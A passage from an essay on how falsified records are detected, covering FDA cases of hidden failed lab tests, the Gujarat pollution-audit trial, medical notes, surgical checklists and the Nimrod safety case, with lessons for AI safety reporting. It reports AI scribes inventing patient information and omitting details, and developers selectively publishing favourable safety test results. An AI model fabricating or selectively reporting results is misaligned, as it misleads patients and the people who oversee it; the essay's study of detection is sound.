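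Real test results are seldom fully independent. If an impurity is spread evenly through a batch and the instrument is precise, the batch will keep failing however often the analyst retests it. Retesting helps a cheat more when contamination is patchy or the measurement is noisy. Microbes, for example, spread unevenly through a water system, so a clean sample from a tap does little to rule out contamination found in an earlier one. The FDA told Spa De Soleil that, from May 2024 through July 2025, the firm had failed to properly investigate 51 results outside its limits or specifications for the water it used in its products. The firm took new samples until the microbiological tests passed, and continued to use the water.

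The same arithmetic applies to AI safety tests. A developer that tries five versions of a test and publishes the most favorable result is acting much like a laboratory that tests a batch five times and reports only the best one. The developer may have good reasons to change the test, but readers can judge those reasons only if they know about the earlier attempts.

Laboratories can also revise the report itself. *Tentamus India Private Limited MARCS-CMS 720463* (2026) is the FDA's letter of March 3, 2026, to a laboratory in Hyderabad that tests drugs for other companies. In September 2023, the laboratory reported that the microbes in a sample were "Too Numerous to Count". It then issued two revised reports with a passing count for the same sample and test date. Tentamus had no investigation or documents to explain the change. It replied that the sample was not for the US market and that the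 customer had told it not to investigate, because the test was for information only. The FDA answered that an agreement with a customer does not cancel a laboratory's duty to investigate.

### Removing the traces

FDA investigators at Ava found several deleted gas chromatography sequences, each a series of injections, in a computer's recycle bin. Some were from system suitability tests and others from stability tests, which show whether a drug lasts until its expiry date. Ava said that an employee had deleted the files without telling a supervisor, and that a software update had let users get around the access restrictions.

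In a letter of September 30, 2021, the FDA reported about 36 deleted files or folders in another laboratory's recycle bin. The company called them working copies and said the originals were still in its database. Beijing Taiyang Pharmaceutical said it had deleted results to reduce the number of chromatograms on its hard drives, according to an FDA letter of October 2016 excerpted by the compliance company Ofni Systems. The agency replied that this did not justify excluding data. According to the same letter, also copied in PharmaCompass' *Beijing Taiyang receives FDA warning letter*, managers had acknowledged that laboratory employees could delete and repeat tests when they got undesirable results.

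Shared logins make it difficult to find out who deleted a file. Ava's staff shared a username and password for HPLC equipment, and analysts had administrator rights that let them modify and delete data. At the Zizhu factory, analysts could use a shared account to rename files, delete original data and change the computer's clock without leaving a trace of who had done it. An audit trail is much less useful in such a laboratory because it can show that the shared user deleted a file at 3 p.m., but not which analyst did it.

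Setting back a computer's clock lets an analyst give a new test result an old date. The Zizhu analysts admitted to the FDA that they had done this and repeated tests. They had deleted or overwritten the first results, and the factory reported only passing results. ECA Academy's *Two new FDA Warning Letters for API Manufacturers in China* describes a similar case at Chongqing Lummy Pharmaceutical, which received its warning letter on June 21, 2016. An analyst there had set a computer's clock back to make a test appear seven months old. FDA inspectors found both deceptions by reading the audit trails.

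Staff can backdate paper records without resetting a clock. On August 14, 2025, during the FDA's inspection of Tentamus, the laboratory manager was signing records and dating them March 6. Tentamus suspended the supervisor involved. The FDA noted that it had already cited the firm over several inspections for failing to record information when the work was done.

If the audit trail is switched off, there may be no record of any of this. *Adamson Analytical Laboratories, Inc. MARCS-CMS 614644* (2021) is an FDA letter of August 17 to a contract laboratory in Corona, California. Adamson ran its chromatography instruments without an active audit trail from at least April 2018 until February 2021. Analysts could delete sequences and switch the audit trail on or off themselves.

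Adamson turned on the audit trails 20 days before the inspection began. The FDA had cited a similar violation in 2016, and the managers at the time had promised to correct it. The laboratory changed ownership, and in 2021 the new managers promised to remove the analysts' administrator rights. But the documents they sent as proof showed that users still had those rights.

The FDA's complaint was that missing controls had made it possible to delete and alter data at Adamson, not that the firm had invented results. All the results from those years may have been genuine, but the laboratory had lost the best means of showing it. Other firms lacked the same controls. Seven of Zizhu's HPLC systems had the audit trail disabled, and in *Green Wave Analytical LLC* (2022) the FDA described a laboratory that ran an HPLC instrument without one.

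### Blank forms and other people's certificates

Uncontrolled blank forms let staff fill in a record late, or throw away an awkward page and start again. In the Zizhu batch records, inspectors found missing weights and volumes, with sticky notes on which the quality assurance department had told operators to enter them. Staff had also deliberately left spaces in cleaning records and equipment logs to fill in later. At Tentamus, someone had signed and dated five blank maintenance forms.

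The usual defense is for the quality unit to issue numbered forms, keep a list of them and account for every one. Spoiled forms stay in the file with an explanation. Bound notebooks with numbered pages work the same way, because a missing page leaves a gap in the numbering. The list can also reveal false dates. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported a case in which an analyst and a reviewer had both dated a worksheet July 29, 2011, although the quality department had not issued it until July 31. The analyst admitted backdating it.

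A logbook of lot numbers is useful only if there is just one. In *Chemspec Chemicals Private Limited* (2025), a letter dated December 23, the FDA reported that an Indian manufacturer's quality unit kept two logbooks for issuing lot numbers. The firm had also released drug ingredient lots without batch manufacturing records.

Electronic templates cause other problems. Adamson's microbiology worksheets came with the analyst's identity already filled in, which undermines the "attributable" part of ALCOA because the name no longer shows that the person did anything. Other worksheets there used unvalidated formulas to calculate how well a product killed bacteria, and some gave negative reductions, which would mean the bacteria had multiplied. The FDA said this called the data from those worksheets into question.

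The FDA guidance covers this kind of error. Showing that a software platform works as designed doesn't show that a particular form contains the right calculations, so a firm has to check the form as well. The same applies to software that fills in AI model cards. If the template has the wrong formula, the software will repeat the error in every card, and the cards will look consistent with one another. In April 2026, the FDA also addressed a drug firm's AI-written procedures in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026).

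Drug makers also rely on certificates from their suppliers. A manufacturer may accept a supplier's figures for strength and purity if it periodically checks that the supplier's tests are reliable, but it must still run at least one test of its own to confirm the identity of each lot. According to the FDA, Spa De Soleil did not adequately check its suppliers' tests or confirm the identity of its ingredients. One ingredient was glycerin, which needs a specific test for two toxic chemicals, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. Ingredients contaminated with these chemicals have killed people in several countries. The FDA did not report finding either chemical in the firm's products, but the firm had not run the test that would have detected them.

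A company relying on a certificate can thus be several steps removed from anyone who saw the data. The manufacturer relies on the supplier, which may rely on a contract laboratory such as Adamson or Tentamus. If none of them repeats a test, five companies holding the certificate provide no more evidence than one.

### Able and Ranbaxy

Quality staff at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, helped to hide the bad batches they were meant to stop. According to the Department of Justice's charges against one defendant, Dilip Patel, the conspiracy ran from around 1999 to May 19, 2005, and its main aim was to create false records to win FDA approval for generic drugs and conceal failed quality tests from the agency. The Department also accused Jose Concepcion, a quality control supervisor, of joining the scheme. It said the failures had to stay hidden because, if the FDA learned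 of them, it might seize products and Able might have to recall others.

BioSpace's *FDA Debars Former Able Laboratories Employees* lists routine retesting of failed samples until they passed, and reports that included only the passes. Some staff also forged the underlying notebooks. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA debars four QC officials over Able Labs recall scandal* (2012) describes the FDA's allegations against each of four officials it barred from the industry. The FDA alleged that former laboratory manager Jyotin Parikh supervised false entries in chemists' notebooks to support an application for a new generic drug, and that Concepcion manipulated stability data for a painkiller in December 2001.

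Another of the four, Shashikant Shah, was the vice president in charge of quality. This greatly weakened Able's internal approvals, since a second signature is a safeguard only if the signer might refuse. Six former employees, all from quality control, had pleaded guilty by August 2007. In their plea agreements, they described a "secret project" directed by the highest levels of the company (Pink Sheet, *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings*, 2007).

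In May 2005, Able suspended all shipments after discovering the faulty testing. Its shares lost 75% of their value in one trading day, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it filed for bankruptcy in July. All its products came off the market. Shah pleaded guilty in March 2007 to conspiring to commit securities fraud and distribute adulterated drugs. A later FDA notice, *Shashikant Shah* (2012), also gives the grounds for barring Ashish Macwan, who started as a chemist in the same department and pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

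Ranbaxy, a much larger Indian company, made generic drugs for the American market. On May 13, 2013, its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three were for drugs from two Indian plants that did not meet required standards, and four were for false statements to the government, Business Standard reported. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). That was the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer at the time.

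Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) names the plants as Paonta Sahib and Dewas. Ranbaxy also admitted that it had not filed required reports with the FDA, including field alerts, which warn the agency about problems with drugs already on sale. It kept selling an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed stability testing, according to Getnick Law's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. Ranbaxy acknowledged that its testing records were incomplete and its stability program inadequate. It also said in 2013 that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had fully cooperated.

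The government got its first information from a company insider, former Ranbaxy executive Dinesh Thakur. He sued under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (Eban, 2013) reported that the court unsealed the lawsuit on the day of the plea. Thakur received about $49 million of the settlement, according to *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (Associated Press, 2013). He said he had gone to the authorities only after the company failed to correct the problems.

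An insider like Thakur can know that a missing test once existed, which an outsider can't easily learn from a file that looks complete. But Thakur also had a financial interest in the case, so the government still needed records and admissions to prove it. The FDA requires firms to formally investigate every tip about falsified records, whatever its source, and suggests anonymous reporting systems. Such a system would have been much less useful at Able if reports had gone to the head of quality.

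### How common is it?

Enforcement records do not show how many drug makers hide failed tests, because they include only the firms that were caught. If the FDA caught 40 firms in a year, its records would look the same whether those were 80% of 50 guilty firms or 10% of 400.

The yearly totals of FDA warning letters are inconclusive. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 303 letters about drugs and biological products in the 2025 fiscal year, up 59% from 190 the year before. Of the 303 letters, 143 came from reviews of websites, labels and advertising. Only 135 followed an inspection, and 16 of those went to people or companies running clinical studies. The total may also have risen because the FDA was looking harder.

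These letters probably also overrepresent careless concealment, because people who leave files in a recycle bin are easier to catch than people who run tests on an instrument that no inspector knows about. The letters show what can happen, and perhaps what is easiest to find, but they are poor evidence about the most skillful deceptions.

A violation also doesn't always mean that a drug was bad. Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if the factory's methods break the CGMP rules, even if nothing is wrong with the tablet. Both results in Ava's second case were within the limit. A warning letter also contains the FDA's findings but only a summary of the firm's reply, and some of the disputed evidence is ambiguous. For example, Ava's usage log had entries for tests on an infrared spectrometer from September 23 to 30, 2025, but the audit trail recorded no activity. Perhaps nobody ran the tests,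 but an analyst told inspectors that the system often crashed, and the firm had not properly investigated how the crashes affected its records. The guilty pleas at Able and Ranbaxy are much stronger evidence of deceit.

### What gave the firms away

Certificates failed as evidence because the people who hid the failed results also controlled what went into the certificates. Reading the certificates more closely would not have helped much, since analysts had kept repeating tests until the figures met the specification.

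Inspectors usually caught the deception by comparing two records that should have matched. For example, the number of injections in the audit trail did not match the procedure, or a worksheet was dated before the quality department issued the form. At Beijing Taiyang, managers said on November 16, 2015 that the firm had stopped making an ingredient in September. Inspectors then found audit trails showing multiple tests on batches of it from November 5 and 6, according to the FDA letter that Ofni Systems excerpts. Making every related log and form agree with a false document is much harder than writing the document, especially if the forger has forgotten that some of those records exist.

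Raw files are therefore most useful with their metadata. If an analyst sets back the clock before running a test, the chromatogram may be a genuine measurement with a false date. Likewise, a folder of authentic passing results does not show how many failures someone removed. An AI developer could publish 100 genuine safety test transcripts and leave out 20 bad ones, and a reader could study all 100 without noticing. An automatic, numbered log of every run, including those that staff stopped early, would reveal the omission. Similarly, the FDA tells laboratories to save chromatography data after each injection, rather than after a complete set, and to investigate aborted injections.

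Zizhu's audit trails exposed the manipulation, but the overwritten results were gone, so nobody could learn how bad they had been. Someone also has to review audit trails. Ava had no written procedure for reviewing them before it released a batch, and the FDA rejected Adamson's offer to review only a subset of its trails. Software could flag clock changes, deletions and extra injections, but people would still have to investigate what it flagged.

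As the FDA's inspection of Tentamus began, the investigator saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags, which contained torn analytical records, including chromatographic results and spreadsheets with handwritten notes. The original data for one study of a test method was in the bags, and the official file had only handwritten values. An inspector who worked only from files the company chose to send would have missed the bags. The firm said the torn records had nothing to do with drugs for the United States. A microbiology manager also told the investigator that senior management had instructed him not to share details of internal audits.

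Beijing Taiyang barred inspectors from a warehouse, according to *FDA Warns Chinese Drug Manufacturer for Limiting Inspection, Systemic Data Manipulation* (Brennan, 2016). The FDA had responded earlier in 2016 by putting the firm on import alert, which effectively stopped its shipments to the United States. Few outside readers of AI safety documents could respond to a refusal in that way.

Unannounced inspections can also help, because a factory that knows when inspectors are coming has time to clean up. *Alchymars ICM SM Private Limited MARCS-CMS 724429* (2026), an FDA letter dated May 21, followed one such inspection in Tamil Nadu, India. The investigator saw cracked and taped gaskets and rust-like residue on surfaces that touched the product. One piece of equipment had wet paint on it during production. In its cleaning and maintenance records, the firm had described the condition of all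 the damaged equipment as "ok".

Alchymars blamed the false entries on "insufficient inspection rigor". The FDA wanted to know why the firm's many checklists and procedures had not caught such obvious damage. The entries may have been closer to what Power calls ritual than to deceit.

It is hard to tell from one visit how much the surprise mattered. With a few weeks' notice, the firm could have replaced the gaskets and let the paint dry, but it might have overlooked the damage again, as its own inspectors had. Comparing announced and unannounced visits would not settle this if the FDA mainly surprises factories it already suspects, because those would probably do worse anyway. A fair test would give advance notice to a random selection of similar factories, then compare what inspectors find there with what they find at the rest.

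## Field studies that compare records with what happened

Enforcement cases don't show how common false records are. Researchers can estimate this by choosing a sample in advance, measuring the event themselves and comparing their result with the record. Such studies are rare, probably because it is expensive to have someone in the factory or the emergency room. The best one is about pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

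Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gas, and wrote a report in a fixed format. Each audit team needed four members with specified degrees, had to renew its certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

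*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The board trusted the audits so little that its review was mostly a formality.

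The economists worked with the board on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things there:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
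4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the other plants without warning their auditors. This let the researchers measure how accurate audits were under the old system.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. The legal limit for particles in boiler gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported 93% of the plants as within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even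 at plants where the true number would have looked better.

Advance notice, rather than false reporting, could explain part of the gap. Auditors made appointments, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day, while back-checkers arrived unannounced. But emissions fluctuate, so plants that cleaned up for a day would have had trouble hitting the same narrow band so consistently.

Auditors reported much more truthfully under the new system. The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows are rough estimates that assume auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

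| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a dirty reading got a pass | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reported pass was really dirty | 34% | 8% |

On that assumption, the third row is also the likelihood ratio of a passing audit. A pass gave the board very little information under the old system but was fairly good evidence under the new one. Some auditors were still inventing numbers under the new system, where 39% of particle readings were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

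The result is not explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the reformed system. The qualifications and the report template were the same under both.

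Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence is mainly about water. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The board issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate by almost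 half.

The experiment can't show which changes mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately, and the economists doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

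Some evidence bears on the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but auditors were also assigned new plants at that point, and the researchers had not randomized the bonus. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also reported more accurately, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

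J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment a national rule for environmental audits, but left the size and payment of fees to guidelines. If the parts of the package depend on one another, as Duflo and colleagues believed, those guidelines could matter as much as the rule. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors, as auditors had with plants.

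### Medical notes filled in from templates

Doctors have less reason than Gujarat's auditors to invent results, but they also work with fixed forms. In 1995, the US government's health insurance agency introduced rules that tied doctors' pay partly to what they documented. Electronic records then made it easy to insert blocks of normal findings with a click or a stock phrase.

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such notes matched what doctors did. Between 2016 and 2018, trained observers followed nine licensed doctors training in emergency medicine through 180 patient visits at two hospitals. The observers recorded the conversations and ticked off each part of the physical examination as they saw it. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time. When they learned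 its real purpose, three of the original twelve withdrew, so the nine who stayed may have written more accurate notes than average.

The "review of systems" in an emergency note records the doctor's questions about symptoms in up to 14 body systems. The typical note documented all 14, but the typical recording confirmed five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. More than half of the notes contained a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as documenting all 14. Even when they ignored that statement, the recordings confirmed only 54%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53% of the entries they could check. Of the entries on the list, 16% contained nothing an observer could verify, such as "respirations unlabored".

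Among patients with abdominal, genital or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of those areas lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations. The doctors had evidently examined the area of the complaint and let the rest of the note be filled in without an examination. A later reader can't tell which examinations took place, because notes use much the same words for a normal abdomen that someone pressed and a normal ear that nobody looked into.

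An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who could have missed a subtle examination, and doctors sometimes saw patients without an observer present. The researchers tried to compensate by giving doctors the benefit of the doubt when it was unclear which body system a symptom belonged to. The sample was small, and all the doctors came from one training program. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that automatic text caused many of the inaccuracies, but they could not separate its effect from those of billing pressure or fatigue. Observers confirmed 54% of examination entries in visits with a human scribe and 53% in visits without one.

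### Medical notes written by AI

An AI scribe listens to the visit and drafts the note from what people said rather than from a standard list of normal findings. In tests, AI scribes have often left things out, although in principle this method should make the record match the visit more closely.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, made scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. A doctor in training and a researcher playing the patient read them aloud to two commercial scribes, which produced 44 draft notes. Thirty-one of the drafts contained errors, 127 in all. Eighty-eight were omissions, such as not recording which ear the doctor was describing, and ten were additions. Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a doctor to catch, because they aren't visible on the screen and the doctor has to remember the conversation to notice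 them, perhaps several patients later.

A note can be wrong even when the transcript is accurate. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock visit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace. The note recorded the thumb splint as applied. The clinician had mentioned both treatments, so a check that only looked for the words in the transcript would have passed the note.

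Other omissions happen because the software has no access to the information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that worked from video of 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. It got 98% of the details right with video and 81% with sound alone. Without video, accuracy fell from 97% to 28% for the strength and form of the medicine, which people often show by holding up the packet. Omissions rose from 10 to 358. Better drafting could not have recovered most of those details from the audio.

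Studies disagree on whether AI notes are worse than human ones, partly because they use different human notes for comparison. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, for whom the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, people spoke with accents in two visits, wore masks in one and talked over background noise in one.

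But those clinicians were writing notes for a study. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with the ones clinicians had written for the same 18 appointments as part of their ordinary work. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), mostly because they were better organized and more thorough, but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With only 18 pairs, the accuracy difference could easily be chance. If it is real, a reader who judged the notes by how complete and organized they looked would have preferred the less accurate set.

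The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a comparison of AI and human scribes over 710 emergency visits. Their notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children, and doctors added more text of their own when they used the AI.

These studies mostly compare notes with recordings, scripts or raters' standards. They can show whether a scribe reported the conversation accurately, but not whether the doctor examined the ear. Checking the examination would require observers in the room, as in the emergency study.

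Buyers also rely on documents about the scribes themselves. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, reviewed how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors for health care providers to buy from. All 20 had shown some problem with accuracy or completeness in simple tests. Nine had invented patient information, 12 had recorded something incorrectly and 17 had missed key details about mental health, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

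The tests had found the problems, but the results had little effect on vendors' scores. Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could count for as much as 30%, so a product could get no marks for accuracy and still score 96%. Missing paperwork didn't stop the province from approving vendors either. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), eleven of the approved vendors had not submitted the required outside reports or security certificates, and five lacked required risk or privacy assessments. The same article quotes a consultant's objection that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. That may be true, but it is also a reason to repeat the tests.

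Vendors and hospitals usually answer that a doctor reviews every draft. How well that review works may depend on what the doctor does before seeing the draft. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026), 47 first-year medical students at Yale wrote their own notes on a practice patient, then read an AI note on the same visit and revised theirs. The quality of the students' notes hardly changed, and 55% said the AI note had left out important details. The one notable decline was in the statement of the patient's main complaint. The AI usually omitted how long the symptoms had lasted, and some students apparently dropped this detail when they revised their notes.

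Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that the students noticed omissions because they had already made their own judgments. The study had no group that started from the AI draft, so it didn't test this explanation. In a clinic, however, the draft normally comes first.

### Surgical checklists

A surgical checklist is both a safety measure and a record. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through some of them aloud before anesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room.

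*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterward, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes or the attention of being studied may have caused some of the improvement.

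Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, and they reported using them in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could easily have been due to chance. The checklists may still have had a modest benefit, but nothing close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study.

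Perhaps checklists add little in hospitals that are already fairly safe. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher, instead suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the teams had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario's figures can't show which explanation is right because the hospitals reported their own compliance.

Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, observed 142 operations on children at a hospital whose records showed 100% completion of the checks due before the first cut. The teams never completed all 13 checks, and on average they did four. They nearly always confirmed the patient's name and the procedure and dealt with antibiotics, but they did each of the other checks less than 60% of the time. As in the emergency notes, people did the parts that obviously mattered and recorded the others as done without always doing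 them.

There is reasonable evidence that the surgical safety checklist works when teams complete it. Van Klei and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 25,513 patients at a Dutch hospital. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the odds of death were 56% lower than before the checklist was introduced if teams had completed it. There was no clear improvement if teams had completed only part of it or none. This comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

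A Norwegian trial largely avoids that problem. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance. A gap between what staff recorded and what they did is therefore a plausible explanation for Ontario's disappointing result, though nobody observed enough operations there to prove it.

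### What carries over to AI developers

Back-checks are the easiest of these methods to apply to AI. An outside group could pick a random fifth of the results in a system card, rerun the tests on the same model and compare the scores. Rechecking should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested. The group would need the original prompts and settings, and some scores would still differ by chance. A rerun with the stated settings could also have exposed the mislabelled test runs that Gray Swan found behind Anthropic's earlier cards. The group has to choose the results at random and after publication, or the developer could take extra care over the ones it expects outsiders to check.

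The resources used for testing can also help show whether it was done. Gujarat's audits were suspicious because they cost less than it would have cost to take the measurements they reported. An AI developer's records of computing time and staff hours could show whether anyone ran the tests at the scale the document describes. The document's length can't show this, because software can now write the pages.

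Doctors' notes and checklists suggest that staff will probably run the tests that seem relevant to a release and fill in the other sections from the template, so those sections are the place to look for empty entries. In an emergency room this is often harmless, since an unexamined ear rarely matters to a patient with stomach pain. It may be more harmful for an AI system, whose worst failures could come in a use that nobody considered relevant. Counting completed sections would be no more useful than the 100% completion rate in the children's operating rooms. Reviewers of machine-written drafts could also write down the main findings from the raw records before reading the draft, as the Yale students did, though the benefit is still unproven.

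Other conditions in Gujarat have no close equivalent in AI. The law listed the pollutants and set a limit for each, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own tests and decide what counts as a worrying result. A back-check can show that a score is genuine, but the score is weak evidence of safety if the test was easy. The researchers also had readings from hundreds of similar plants, enough to see that many clustered just below the limit. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they run different tests, so a similar pattern would be very hard to detect.

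The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of them had their utilities disconnected at least once, and the plants that cut their pollution were mainly those at risk of the harshest penalties. More accurate reports about AI models would help readers in any case, but the trial gives little reason to expect developers to make their models safer in response unless a bad report had consequences for them. Gujarat's results also suggest that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluators.

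## Accident inquiries: safety papers that hid known dangers

Accident inquiries sometimes show why people accepted records that were wrong, because investigators can read internal files and question the people who signed. Field studies rarely show this, though they can measure how often records are wrong. However, inquiries follow disasters, so investigators seldom see the equally poor documents that did no harm.

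### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire after refueling in the air over Afghanistan. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe, the cross-feed duct, in a compartment called a dry bay. The crew could not get to the fire, and the bay had no system to put it out.

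Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the defence secretary for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that it was avoidable, and that the best chance to prevent it was when companies and officials drew up the aircraft's safety case.

Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety case writers start with an overall claim, split it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For an aircraft, they list the hazards, grade each one and explain what keeps it under control. AI developers' risk reports make much the same kind of argument. Britain first required safety cases for hazardous industrial sites in 1984, according to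 Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, and for military aircraft in 2002.

BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that built the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer. The review's more precise executive summary shows that the ministry's own team made one of the worst mistakes.

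BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to a summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two figures can't be added because some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. So the fatal danger was in the file, but BAE had not properly assessed it.

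Much of what BAE did write was wrong. *MASSC*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, now uses the Nimrod as a cautionary example and describes several of the errors.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
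| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
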